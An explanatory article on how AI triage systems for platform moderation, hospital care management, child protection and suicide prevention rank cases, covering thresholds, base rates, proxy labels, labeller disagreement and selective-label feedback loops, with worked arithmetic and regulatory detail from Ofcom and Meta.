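# How Training Data, Thresholds and Company Safeguards Decide Which Harms an AI Triage System Puts First

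## What an automated triage system does

An automated triage system is software that scores incoming items and decides which to act on, which to pass to a person, and in what order. The word "triage" comes from medicine, where staff sort arriving patients by urgency. On an online platform, the items are posts, images, messages and users' complaints about them. Hospitals, child protection agencies and welfare offices use similar software to sort patients, referrals and claims. In each setting, more cases arrive than staff can examine at once, so the order determines which ones wait.

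Large platforms usually prioritise this material rather than review it in order of arrival. They consider how many people are seeing an item or could see it, how severe it is, and how the platform learned of it, according to *Volume 2 Service design and user choice*, in which Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explained its first rules on illegal content in December 2024.

### From report to outcome

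In a hypothetical case, a man writes under a photograph of his former partner that she will not live to see the weekend, and a friend of hers reports it. The platform's software may already have detected the threat. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its software checks content when someone posts it and removes most violating material before any user reports it.

The post then goes to a classifier, a model that scores each item for belonging to a category, in this case "threat of violence". Its developers trained it on many past posts, each with a label, the answer the classifier learns to reproduce. Reviewers supply labels as they work. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, a reviewer who finds a violation marks the policy it broke, and that mark becomes training data.

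If the post scores 0.62, what happens next depends on the threshold, the score at which the system acts or sends an item to a person. A platform can set several thresholds. For example, it might let the software automatically remove anything above 0.95, send everything between 0.50 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest up. Where to set them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The friend's report does not guarantee that anyone reads the post. When Meta's software can analyse a reported item, it takes the item down or leaves it up without a human decision.

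With a score of 0.62, the post joins a queue. Meta's software routes it to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, then ranks it against everything else they have to review. The post may well stay visible while it waits. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the British minister for online safety, described a measure to make that wait less harmful. It is not yet in force, but is meant to protect children from suspected illegal content in their recommended feeds while the platform assesses it.

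A person then decides whether the suspect post breaks the rules. Under Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the platform can judge the post against the law or, if its own terms already ban that type of content, against those terms. If the post fails either test, the platform should take it down swiftly. The user who posted it can appeal, and separate measures in the code cover how the platform should decide the appeal and act on the result.

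Reports can wait a long time for review. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted a public commitment from X to assess British reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months. X also promised to assess 85% of them within 48 hours, as News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026) reported. Up to 15% of reports can therefore wait more than two days if faster decisions on the others keep the average within 24 hours, and the targets don't specify which ones. Faster review doesn't guarantee good decisions either. X's first quarterly figures showed faster review, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X takes illegal content down, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

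### How rare harm fills the queue with false alarms

The post in the example was a real threat. Most of what reaches a reviewer may not be, and the reason is arithmetic.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 items a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. The prevalence, the share of items that are harmful, is then 0.1%. The classifier flags 900 of the harmful items and misses the other 100, so its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless items, producing 9,990 false alarms.

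| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 (false alarms) | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, even though the classifier finds nine in ten harmful items and wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless ones.

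In general, if p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the share of harmless items that the classifier flags:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is small, false alarms outnumber real cases among the flagged items. With r and f unchanged, the same classifier would have a precision of about 48% if 1% of items were harmful, but below 1% if the harm were ten times rarer than in the example. The gravest harms tend to be rare, so a classifier for credible threats to life needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one for spam to give reviewers the same proportion of real cases.

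Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The system in the example gives the right answer on 98.99% of items, which is less than the 99.9% that software would get if it never flagged anything.

User reports have the same problem. Ofcom cites figures showing that Trustpilot, a consumer review site, judged 12.4% of consumers' reports accurate in 2021, and that Reddit acted on 6.27% of the 31.3 million user reports it received that year. The Reddit figure isn't strictly a measure of precision, because the remaining reports include duplicates and reports of posts that Reddit had already dealt with. Still, a platform that reads reports in the order they arrive will spend most of its time on posts it does nothing about.

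On a real platform, nobody knows the figure of 1,000 in advance. Recall and prevalence both depend on harmful items the system did not flag, so someone has to look for them. Ofcom asks providers of large or multi-risk services to establish a baseline for how often each kind of illegal content occurs, as far as their internal data allow. A company can also measure prevalence by views instead of items, which comes closer to how many people the harm reached. Companies sometimes resist sharing such numbers. Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom's demand for moderation data, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026).

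### Why the order matters as much as detection

Suppose the platform has enough reviewers for 3,000 items a day. If they review items in order of arrival, they reach about 248 of the 900 harmful items the classifier flagged. Nearly 8,000 flagged items remain, and another 10,890 arrive the next day.

Raising recall from 90% to 99% would help this platform only a little. It would flag 90 more harmful items and raise the number that reviewers reach to about 270. Halving the false alarms would raise that number to about 458. Ranking the flagged items so that two-thirds of the harmful ones fall in the first 3,000 places would raise it to 600, without changing what the classifier flags.

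The 900 also vary in how serious they are. If ten of them are threats that someone means to carry out, reviewers working in order of arrival will reach about three on the first day. The rest stay in the backlog, but they still count towards the 90% recall because the system flagged them, even if nobody reads them until after the weekend.

Meta says it changed its own method for a related reason. Its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on content that people had reported, so they spent too much time on minor or plainly harmless posts and too little on the most severe ones. Many of the resulting decisions were also of little use for training the software.

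### What Meta and Ofcom put first

Meta now uses three main factors to decide what its reviewers see first: severity, virality and likelihood of violating. Meta defines severity as how likely it is "that the content could lead to harm", online or offline. Virality is how quickly the content is being shared, and likelihood of violating is how likely the content is to break Meta's policies.

Meta explains severity as how likely a harm is, although the word ordinarily means how bad the harm would be. A small scam may be almost certain to cost somebody twenty pounds, while a vague threat will probably come to nothing but could end in a killing. Meta presumably means both, since it also says that it prioritises "high-severity content with the potential for offline harm" and elsewhere gives terrorism and suicide as examples. Its account omits the weights that decide whether a fast-spreading minor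 violation ranks above a grave one that hardly anybody has seen.

Ofcom asks for something similar from providers of large or multi-risk services. Under measure ICU C5 of its code, a provider should "prepare and apply a policy" on which content it reviews first. In setting the policy it should have regard to at least these matters:

- the desirability of keeping down the number of UK users who encounter a given item of illegal content;
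- the severity of the potential harm to UK users, including whether the item looks like "priority illegal content" (content tied to offences that the Online Safety Act singles out), what the service's risk assessment found, and the potential harm to children;
- the likelihood that the item is illegal, including whether it came from a "trusted flagger", an organisation with a record of accurate reports.

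The wording of this measure is the same in Ofcom's *Draft Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, the text from December 2024, and in the consolidated draft of June 2026. The first codes came into force in March 2025, according to the *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments no 2 to the illegal content codes*. Ofcom submitted more amendments in November 2026, and its summary of them in *Online Safety* (2026) mentions no change to this measure. A provider that follows the code counts as complying with the duties it covers, while one that uses another method must keep a record of how that method meets those duties.

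Ofcom deliberately made "have regard to" a soft requirement. A provider has to consider the factors, but it can decide that one of them hardly applies to its service, and Ofcom prescribes no formula. Mega, a file-storage company, objected that nobody can judge the severity or legality of content without reviewing it first. Ofcom replied that platforms already do this using signals outside the content itself. For example, if a complaint form has categories, a provider can put a complaint about child sexual abuse ahead of one about copyright. The reply is fair, but it means that the order depends on guesses made before anyone has reviewed the content, such as the category chosen on a form or a classifier's score.

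Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, objected to another part of Ofcom's draft, which proposed "virality" as a factor. Refuge pointed out that so-called honour-based abuse can cause harm without spreading at all. Ofcom dropped the word, mainly because companies used it in different senses, but kept the idea of reach. It accepted that reach alone would be a bad guide. Few people typically encounter child sexual abuse material, and a threat or an intimate image may be aimed at a single person, yet the harm is severe. Ofcom therefore had providers consider severity alongside reach.

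Ofcom declined to add particular harms to the list, although Refuge had asked it to include violence against women and another group had asked for the risk of death or serious injury. It reasoned that naming one harm could lower the priority of others that are more common on a given service, leaving that content online for longer. It made an exception for harm to children because the Act requires special protection for them.

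Sometimes it makes sense to reverse this order. Perceptual hash matching compares a kind of digital fingerprint of an image with those of known child abuse images, and the platform should swiftly take down any matches. Human moderators then check a proportion of the matches, and Ofcom wants them to start with the most likely false positives. Once the software has removed an image, human review is most useful where the software may have been wrong.

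### Which harms are the right ones

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what a triage system should put first. It is hard to argue that a death threat should wait behind an insult, but a platform that ranked harms only by gravity might never reach the ordinary frauds and harassment that hurt far more of its users. Ofcom accepts that if a provider finds one illegal harm occurring at scale, it may need to prioritise that harm until users learn that the platform won't permit it. Snap said that a harm which ranks high in law may not occur on a particular service at all.

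A triage system can combine frequency and gravity. Ofcom's view is that the harm from an illegal item depends largely on its severity and the number of people exposed to it. But a reviewer can sometimes do more about a smaller harm than a bigger one. A post that ten million people saw yesterday may have done nearly all its damage, while one that is starting to spread has not. Ofcom lets providers measure reach by the views an item already has or by the views it could still get, but only the second measure reflects what removal would prevent. The man's threat has almost no reach, but reading it on Friday would do much more good than reading it on Monday.

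A platform could instead defer to the law. The British government used severity as one of three criteria when it drew up the list of priority offences, so the list partly reflects how serious each offence is. But the list changes. Ofcom's *Statement new priority offences serious self harm and cyberflashing* confirmed cyberflashing, the sending of unwanted sexual images, as a separate kind of illegal harm, and a system built on the older list would have had no category for it. Some legal content is also dangerous, and Ofcom does not think that priority illegal content should always outrank content that is harmful to children. Meta objected on practical grounds, because it checks posts against its own worldwide policies first and against British law only afterwards.

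Last, the people harmed may rank harms quite differently from a regulator or an engineer. A photograph of a front door with no caption means nothing to most reviewers, but it may be the worst thing on the platform to a woman who has moved house to get away from someone. Researchers at University College London asked Ofcom to have providers look for signals of hidden coercion, such as the abuse of downvotes, mentions and replies, but Ofcom left that to the providers' discretion.

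A classifier can score posts accurately and still put the less harmful one first. Suppose its labels record only whether a post broke a rule, as a stand-in for the harm it did. An advert for counterfeit watches resembles thousands of earlier examples and scores 0.99. A threat under a photograph, which a reader could take for a bitter joke, scores 0.62. Both scores are accurate if 99% of posts like the advert and 62% of posts like the threat break the rules. If the platform sorts by score, the advert goes first. Ofcom found that Facebook gives higher priority to content when its algorithm is confident that moderators will agree it breaks the rules, though Facebook also weighs severity and expected views. Whether those factors put the threat first depends on how much weight Facebook gives them.

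## How a label stands in for harm

Developers might prefer to train a classifier on harm itself instead of on broken rules, but they seldom have a record of the harm. When a man threatens his former partner in a post, the platform's records show that a reviewer marked the post as a threat, but not whether he went to her house that weekend. Developers use the reviewer's mark as a proxy, a recorded quantity that serves as the label in place of the harm.

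For the same reason, it is hard to study how much this matters on platforms. Better evidence comes from health care and child protection, where researchers can sometimes compare a proxy with what happened to people.

### The steps from harm to label

A harm is something that happens to a person. A woman is attacked, for example, or stops leaving her house. An organisation first turns the harm into a concept that staff can apply to many cases, such as "credible threat of violence". It then looks for a proxy in its records, perhaps reviewers' decisions under its threats policy. Finally, it chooses which policies, dates and decisions to count and converts those records into labels, usually a yes or no for each training example.

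Something can go wrong at each step. The concept may leave out part of the harm, as "threat" leaves out an uncaptioned photograph of somebody's front door. The proxy may depend on things unrelated to the concept, such as whether anyone reported the post. The last step can produce a wrong result from accurate records. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, which added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit.

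Jacobs and Wallach borrow their tools from the social sciences, which have long measured things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Their central idea is construct validity, or how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. They treat it as a matter of degree and break it into seven aspects. Content validity, for example, is whether the measure covers everything relevant in the concept and nothing else. Predictive validity is whether the measure correlates with other facts that should accompany the concept. For instance, patients whom a system ranks as sicker should have worse blood test results.

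Developers usually test a classifier by setting aside some labelled examples, training it on the rest, and checking how well it predicts the labels it has not seen. This can't expose a bad proxy, because the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. Comparing the classifier with a rival system may not expose it either. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two scores that both use arrests to stand for crimes will tend to agree, which doesn't show that either one measures crime accurately.

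Random errors in a label largely cancel out over enough examples, but errors that follow a pattern do not, and a classifier can learn the pattern. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height but men do it more often and by a larger amount, so collecting more profiles would not correct the error.

### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

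The best-known demonstration is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

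Health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest need for care, and the algorithm's maker used future cost to represent future need. The label was a patient's total medical spending in a given year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

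Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and medical records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether enrolment would help.

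At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet the algorithm predicted what its makers had trained it to predict. Write R for the score, C for the following year's cost and H for the number of chronic illnesses, with E for an average. Then, roughly:

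E(C | R, Black) = E(C | R, White), but E(H | R, Black) > E(H | R, White)

Patients with equal scores went on to cost about the same, whatever their race, but the Black patients were sicker, so the score was calibrated for cost but not for health. This happened because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudice, each of which lowers a patient's costs without making the patient healthier.

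To measure how much this changed who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the hospital automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the size of the gap, but a hospital could not expect to reach it by changing the label. The simulation used each patient's actual health, which an algorithm has to predict, and swapped patients by race, which the algorithm did not use. To test what a new label could do, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they trained three new algorithms in the same way on different labels and looked at the patients each placed at or above the 97th percentile.

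| Label | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback if the programme exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that saving money was partly the programme's purpose, and that predicting cost was normal across the industry. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the record. Patients who see doctors less may therefore be sicker than their records show.

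Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams kept the inputs and training process but changed the label to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They measured this reduction on past data, not in patients' care. When the paper appeared, they were working, unpaid, on a version for a future release.

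### Predicting what the child-protection system will do

Medical spending depends partly on how the health system treats people. In child protection, the label can be a decision of the system itself.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, the tool scores the referral from 1 to 20, and county staff decide whether to investigate with that score in hand. The first version used two labels, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). One model predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether the child would be referred again within two years if it didn't. Staff saw only the highest score for any child on the referral.

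The number on the screen could therefore come from the weaker label, re-referral. In the department's example of two children, the older scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the call screener sees 15, the highest of the four. That 15 is a forecast that someone will contact the county again, which a hostile neighbour or a worried teacher can do whether or not a child is in danger. The department's methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), acknowledged that the re-referral model had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect than the placement model.

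By 2024 the department described the tool as estimating the probability of a single outcome, safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a commentator's blog post, explains that the tool uses removal as a proxy for serious abuse or neglect.

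A child's removal from home is a better proxy for harm than a second phone call, but it still requires a report, an investigation and a court order. A child whose abuse nobody notices is labelled "no". A family that officials watch closely is more likely to be labelled "yes" than an equally dangerous family that they watch less. Jacobs and Wallach raise the same objection to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and omits crimes that lead to no arrest. If police or social workers pay more attention to one group, a model trained on their decisions will rate that group as more dangerous, and the extra attention that follows may produce more of the same labels.

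The designers responded by checking the score's predictive validity against an outcome the county does not decide. In 2020 Vaithianathan and colleagues published a study of hospital visits for injury among children the model had identified, which the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists among the project's research. Hospital staff treat an injured child whether or not the county opened a case, so a link between high scores and injuries would be evidence that the score reflects danger as well as official habits. The check is still partial, because children get hurt in accidents and much neglect leaves no injury for a hospital to treat.

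Evidence about the tool's effects is encouraging but has the same problem. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) reported that after the county introduced the tool and related policy changes, removals following an investigation fell across all risk groups and differences between Black and White children shrank. But removal is both the label and one of the measures of success. A fall in removals could mean that the county is disrupting fewer families unnecessarily or leaving more children in danger, and the count alone doesn't show which.

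Labels also tend to lose their caveats as people repeat them. Allegheny County's public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A call screener who takes that literally could conclude from a low score that the child is safe, when the score may only mean that a court is unlikely to act.

### When the records do hold the harm

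Sometimes an organisation has a label very close to the harm. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a programme called REACH VET, which scans patients' health records each month and flags the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk of suicide. Staff then review those patients' care and contact them. The model's label is a recorded death by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) gives the model's prediction period as 30 days, while *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 12 months.

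Even this label has errors. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) mentions a study that put the veteran suicide rate from 2014 to 2018 about 37% above the official one. Still, suicide is the harm the programme is meant to prevent, rather than a stand-in for it.

Suicide is rare and hard to predict. Harris and colleagues computed scores for about 6.3 million patients in each of five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide each month, including 3.4 of the 6,276 who were flagged. Flagged patients died by suicide at about 19 times the rate of the others, yet 98.1% of the deaths were among patients who weren't flagged. The extra help that flagged patients got may have prevented some deaths in that group. Harris and colleagues think this effect was small, because an earlier evaluation found 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts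 but no reduction in deaths.

The model did better when attempts were counted along with deaths. The same flagged group contained 14.5% of the two combined, although the VA had not trained the model on attempts. Harris and colleagues suggest retraining it on both, since attempts are far more common. The gain may be small. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes an experiment with patients who had been in contact with the criminal justice system. Retraining the model for this group, with deaths and attempts combined as the outcome, raised precision only from 11.7% to 12.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

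Even with a direct label, the choice of predictors affects who comes first. An investigation by The Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, found that the VA's suicide prevention model gave weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not to sexual trauma during military service. About one in three women veterans report such trauma to the VA, compared with one in 50 men. Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, said officials had considered including the trauma but left it out because it was not among the strongest predictors, according to The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024).

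This may well have been true of the veterans as a whole. Women made up only 4.2% of the 2,842 suicide deaths that Dimambro and colleagues analysed. A fact that matters greatly for women can add almost nothing to a model's overall accuracy when nearly all the deaths are men's.

*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reported that the VA's 2025 revision of the model, REACH VET 2.0, takes account of military sexual trauma and violence by a partner and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* adds that the developers used records of more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, and that the new model identifies cases better than the old one. The revision changed the model's inputs, the facts it uses to make predictions, which can help it find women at risk whom the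 old model overlooked. But dropping race does not by itself make the ranking fair, since the hospital algorithm never used race and still put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

### Breaking a rule and hurting someone

Platforms' labels measure harm less directly than those of any of these agencies. A classifier trained on reviewers' labels learns to predict what a reviewer would decide under the policy. Even a perfect reviewer who saw every post would record whether it broke the policy, not whether it injured anyone. The label also depends on who the reviewers are and which posts reach them.

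Some posts break a rule but do little harm, like a joke between friends that contains a banned word, while others do great harm without breaking any rule. An abuser can send his former partner a friendly birthday message from a new account every day, and a reviewer who sees only one of them will correctly find no violation.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to the order of review. For any post:

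expected harm = P × (average harm if it breaks a rule) + (1 − P) × (average harm if it does not)

P is the probability that the post breaks a rule, and it is the only part of the formula that the classifier estimates. Sorting by P reliably puts the most harmful posts first only if all violations do about the same harm and permitted posts do little. Suppose that one in 200 uncaptioned photographs of houses breaks a privacy rule, but one in 50 shows a woman in hiding that someone has found her. A well-calibrated classifier will score each photograph at about 0.005, so the platform will probably never look at them, even though its accuracy figures will be excellent.

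Platforms have good reasons to judge posts by written rules. Users can read a rule and argue that they didn't break it, whereas a platform that removed whatever upset somebody would be unpredictable and easy to abuse. These reasons support using the label to decide whether to remove a post, but they are much weaker reasons for using it to decide which post a person should read first, since moving a post up the queue takes nothing away from its author.

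A yes-or-no label also discards information that the reviewer may have had. Reviewers might mark both "you won't see the weekend" and "I'll kill you if you eat my leftovers" as violations of the threats policy, and the two posts would then enter the training data with the same label. Recording how serious each violation looked would take less work than the alternatives, although a reviewer's impression of seriousness is also a proxy for harm.

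The problem remains when a language model does the labelling. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that researchers use to judge text. A model that applied the threats policy more consistently than tired reviewers would make the label more reliable, because similar posts would get similar answers, but the label would still only record whether a post broke the policy.

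### How far a better label helps

In the hospital case, choosing a better label was largely the right answer. The patients' records already held their diagnoses and test results, so the researchers could see the error, pick a label closer to illness and measure the improvement.

Someone still had to decide what "better" meant. Obermeyer and colleagues regard both avoidable cost and active illness as reasonable labels, but the choice between them noticeably changes who gets help. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disagreements are often about values, and that people should debate them as such instead of leaving them implicit in the mathematics.

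REACH VET shows another limit on what improving a label can achieve, because its label is already about as good as a label can be. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped refine the original model, told Government Executive that the VA could reach three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide, for the same money, if it applied a different model to veterans who had recently been in hospital. If Kessler is right, the VA would gain more from changing which veterans it assesses than from improving the label.

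In child protection, each of the better outcome measures captures only part of the harm. Hospital records can be used to test a risk score, but a model trained only on injuries would overlook neglect and any abuse that leaves no mark. The county could combine several outcomes, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give an injury relative to a child's removal from home.

For most harms on platforms, there is no direct measure of harm that could replace the label. Fraud is a partial exception because victims lose a definite sum and their banks often know about it, so a platform that obtained the banks' reports could train on losses. No comparable record exists for fear or coercion. A platform could ask a sample of people who reported threats, a month later, what had happened to them. The answers would be useful, but the people in the most danger may be the least able to reply,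 and the sample would leave out people who never report anything.

Acting on a harm also changes the record of it. If a platform removes a threat within minutes and the woman it targeted stays safe, the threat may have been empty or the removal may have worked. A developer who labels the post "no harm" will train the next classifier to treat similar posts as low priority.

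## Whose cases and whose judgments are in the training data

A classifier can learn only from posts that somebody collected and judged. Even with a well-chosen label, the training data may leave out the gravest cases, or include them but with judgments from people who may not have recognised the harm.

### How developers build a labelled set

Developers usually start with posts that reviewers have already dealt with, because those posts already have decisions. They can also pick posts at random, search for words such as "kill", or ask an outside body for material. They write guidelines for the labellers, who may be employees, contractors or volunteers, and often give each post to several people. If the labellers disagree, the developers take a majority vote or ask a senior reviewer to decide.

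A training set fills quickly with examples of common problems such as clickbait. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a labelling model trained on between 1 million and 5 million human-annotated videos for each issue, including clickbait, poor-quality videos and misleading promotions. But if 0.1% of posts are threats, a random sample of 100,000 posts will contain only about 100 threats.

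Labels also vary for reasons that have little to do with the post. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025), a paper on a network of independently run social media servers, lists annotation errors, changing views and differences among administrators.

To get more examples of a rare harm, developers search for it, copy the examples they have, write new ones, or take whatever an older classifier scored highly. All of these methods favour the kinds of threat that developers already know about. A search for "kill", for example, will not find a threat that consists of an uncaptioned photograph of somebody's front door. An unbalanced training set can also lead a classifier to treat harmless words as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts how Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can happen when words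 for an identity appear disproportionately in abusive examples.

Topping up raises the scores as well. Suppose threats make up 20% of the training set but only 0.1% of real posts. If the added threats resemble real ones, developers can correct the score. They work with odds, the chance that a post is a threat divided by the chance that it isn't:

true odds = odds implied by the score × (0.001 / 0.999) ÷ (0.20 / 0.80)

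A score of 0.5 implies even odds, but the correction turns it into a probability of about 0.4%. If a platform skips this step and sorts threats and spam into one queue by score, the queue will favour whichever category's share of the training data its developers raised more. That might put threats first, but only by accident. The correction also can't make up for kinds of threat that are missing from the training set.

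### When most labellers miss the threat

A woman moves house and keeps her new address from her former partner. A month later he writes "Love the new curtains" under one of her photographs. One of the five labellers who see the comment used to work in a women's refuge and marks it as a threat. The other four take it for a compliment, so it enters the training data as harmless by majority vote.

Suppose that one in five people in the pool of labellers would recognise such a message. The chance that at least three out of five randomly chosen labellers recognise it is then:

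10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Out of 1,000 such messages, about 58 are labelled "threat" and the rest "harmless", although a fifth of all the votes were for "threat". Using more labellers makes this worse, and with eleven per message, only about 12 of the 1,000 get the right label. Adding labellers improves the result only when each one is more likely to be right than wrong.

Developers could record the share of votes instead of the winning label, so that the remark about the curtains enters the data as 0.2. This preserves the disagreement but not the reason for it. A joke about stolen leftovers might also get one vote in five, from someone who read it too fast, and the two posts would then look equally threatening.

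Another option is to send a post to a specialist whenever at least one labeller sees a threat. Under the same assumptions, this would catch about 67% of the veiled messages. But if each labeller mistakes a harmless post for a threat 2% of the time, nearly 10% of harmless posts will also go to the specialist, and these will make up almost all of the posts the specialist reviews.

Annotators' beliefs, as well as their expertise, can affect how they label text. In 2022 Sap and colleagues measured annotators' racist beliefs and found that those with stronger ones were less likely to label anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to label African American English, the dialect that many Black Americans speak, as toxic. Sabadin and colleagues cite this as evidence that a toxicity label partly reflects who did the labelling. Using the majority's label removes one annotator's prejudice only if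 most of the others don't share it.

### Posts that nobody looked at

Most posts never reach a labeller at all. Reviewers see what users report and what software flags, so only those posts get a label. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as:

Y = Z × Y*

For a platform, Y* is whether a post is actually harmful (1) or harmless (0), Z is whether anyone selected it for review (1) or not (0), and Y is the recorded label. A threat that nobody reviewed gets the same 0 as a harmless post that a reviewer cleared, unless the developers also keep and use Z.

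Sometimes an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone learns. A child protection hotline learns the outcome of a case only if someone screens it in, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes. After a cardiac arrest, doctors' treatment decisions determine whether anyone learns if the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that testing a model only on cases with known outcomes can give a biased estimate of its performance. For the uncertain cases, the paper uses experts' guesses about what would have happened.

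Platforms often train their next classifier on the labels from one round of review. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 blunt threats a month, which name an act of violence, and 1,000 veiled ones, like the remark about the curtains. In the first month, before the platform has a classifier, users report 80% of the blunt threats and 30% of the veiled ones, and reviewers label every reported threat correctly. The developers count everything else as harmless.

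Suppose also that the classifier can distinguish both kinds of threat from harmless posts, but can't predict which individual threats users will report. It will score blunt threats at 0.80 and veiled ones at 0.30, because those are the proportions labeled "threat". With a threshold of 0.5, it flags every blunt threat and no veiled ones.

In the second month, reviewers read everything the classifier flags, which leaves them time for only half of the remaining user reports. The developers then train a new classifier on that month's labels.

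| | Blunt threats | Veiled threats | Veiled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats each month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Labelled "threat" in month 1 | 800 | 300 | 27% |
| Score from first classifier | 0.80 | 0.30 | |
| Labelled "threat" in month 2 | 1,000 | 150 | 13% |
| Score from second classifier | 1.00 | 0.15 | |

The score for veiled threats fell by half, even though the reviewers judged every post they read correctly and veiled threats were as common as before. From its own figures, the platform would calculate a recall of 87% for the first classifier, which flagged 1,000 of the 1,150 threats labeled in month two, but the true recall was 50%.

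If the developers left unreported posts out of the training set instead of counting them as harmless, the scores would not fall in this way. But veiled threats would still be scarce in the data, and the classifier's only examples of harmless posts would be ones that somebody had reported.

### The same loop in predictive policing

The best-known studies of this loop concern predictive policing, software that sends patrols to places where it predicts crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, so police records are selective too.

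Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use. The estimates combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of Oakland, but estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

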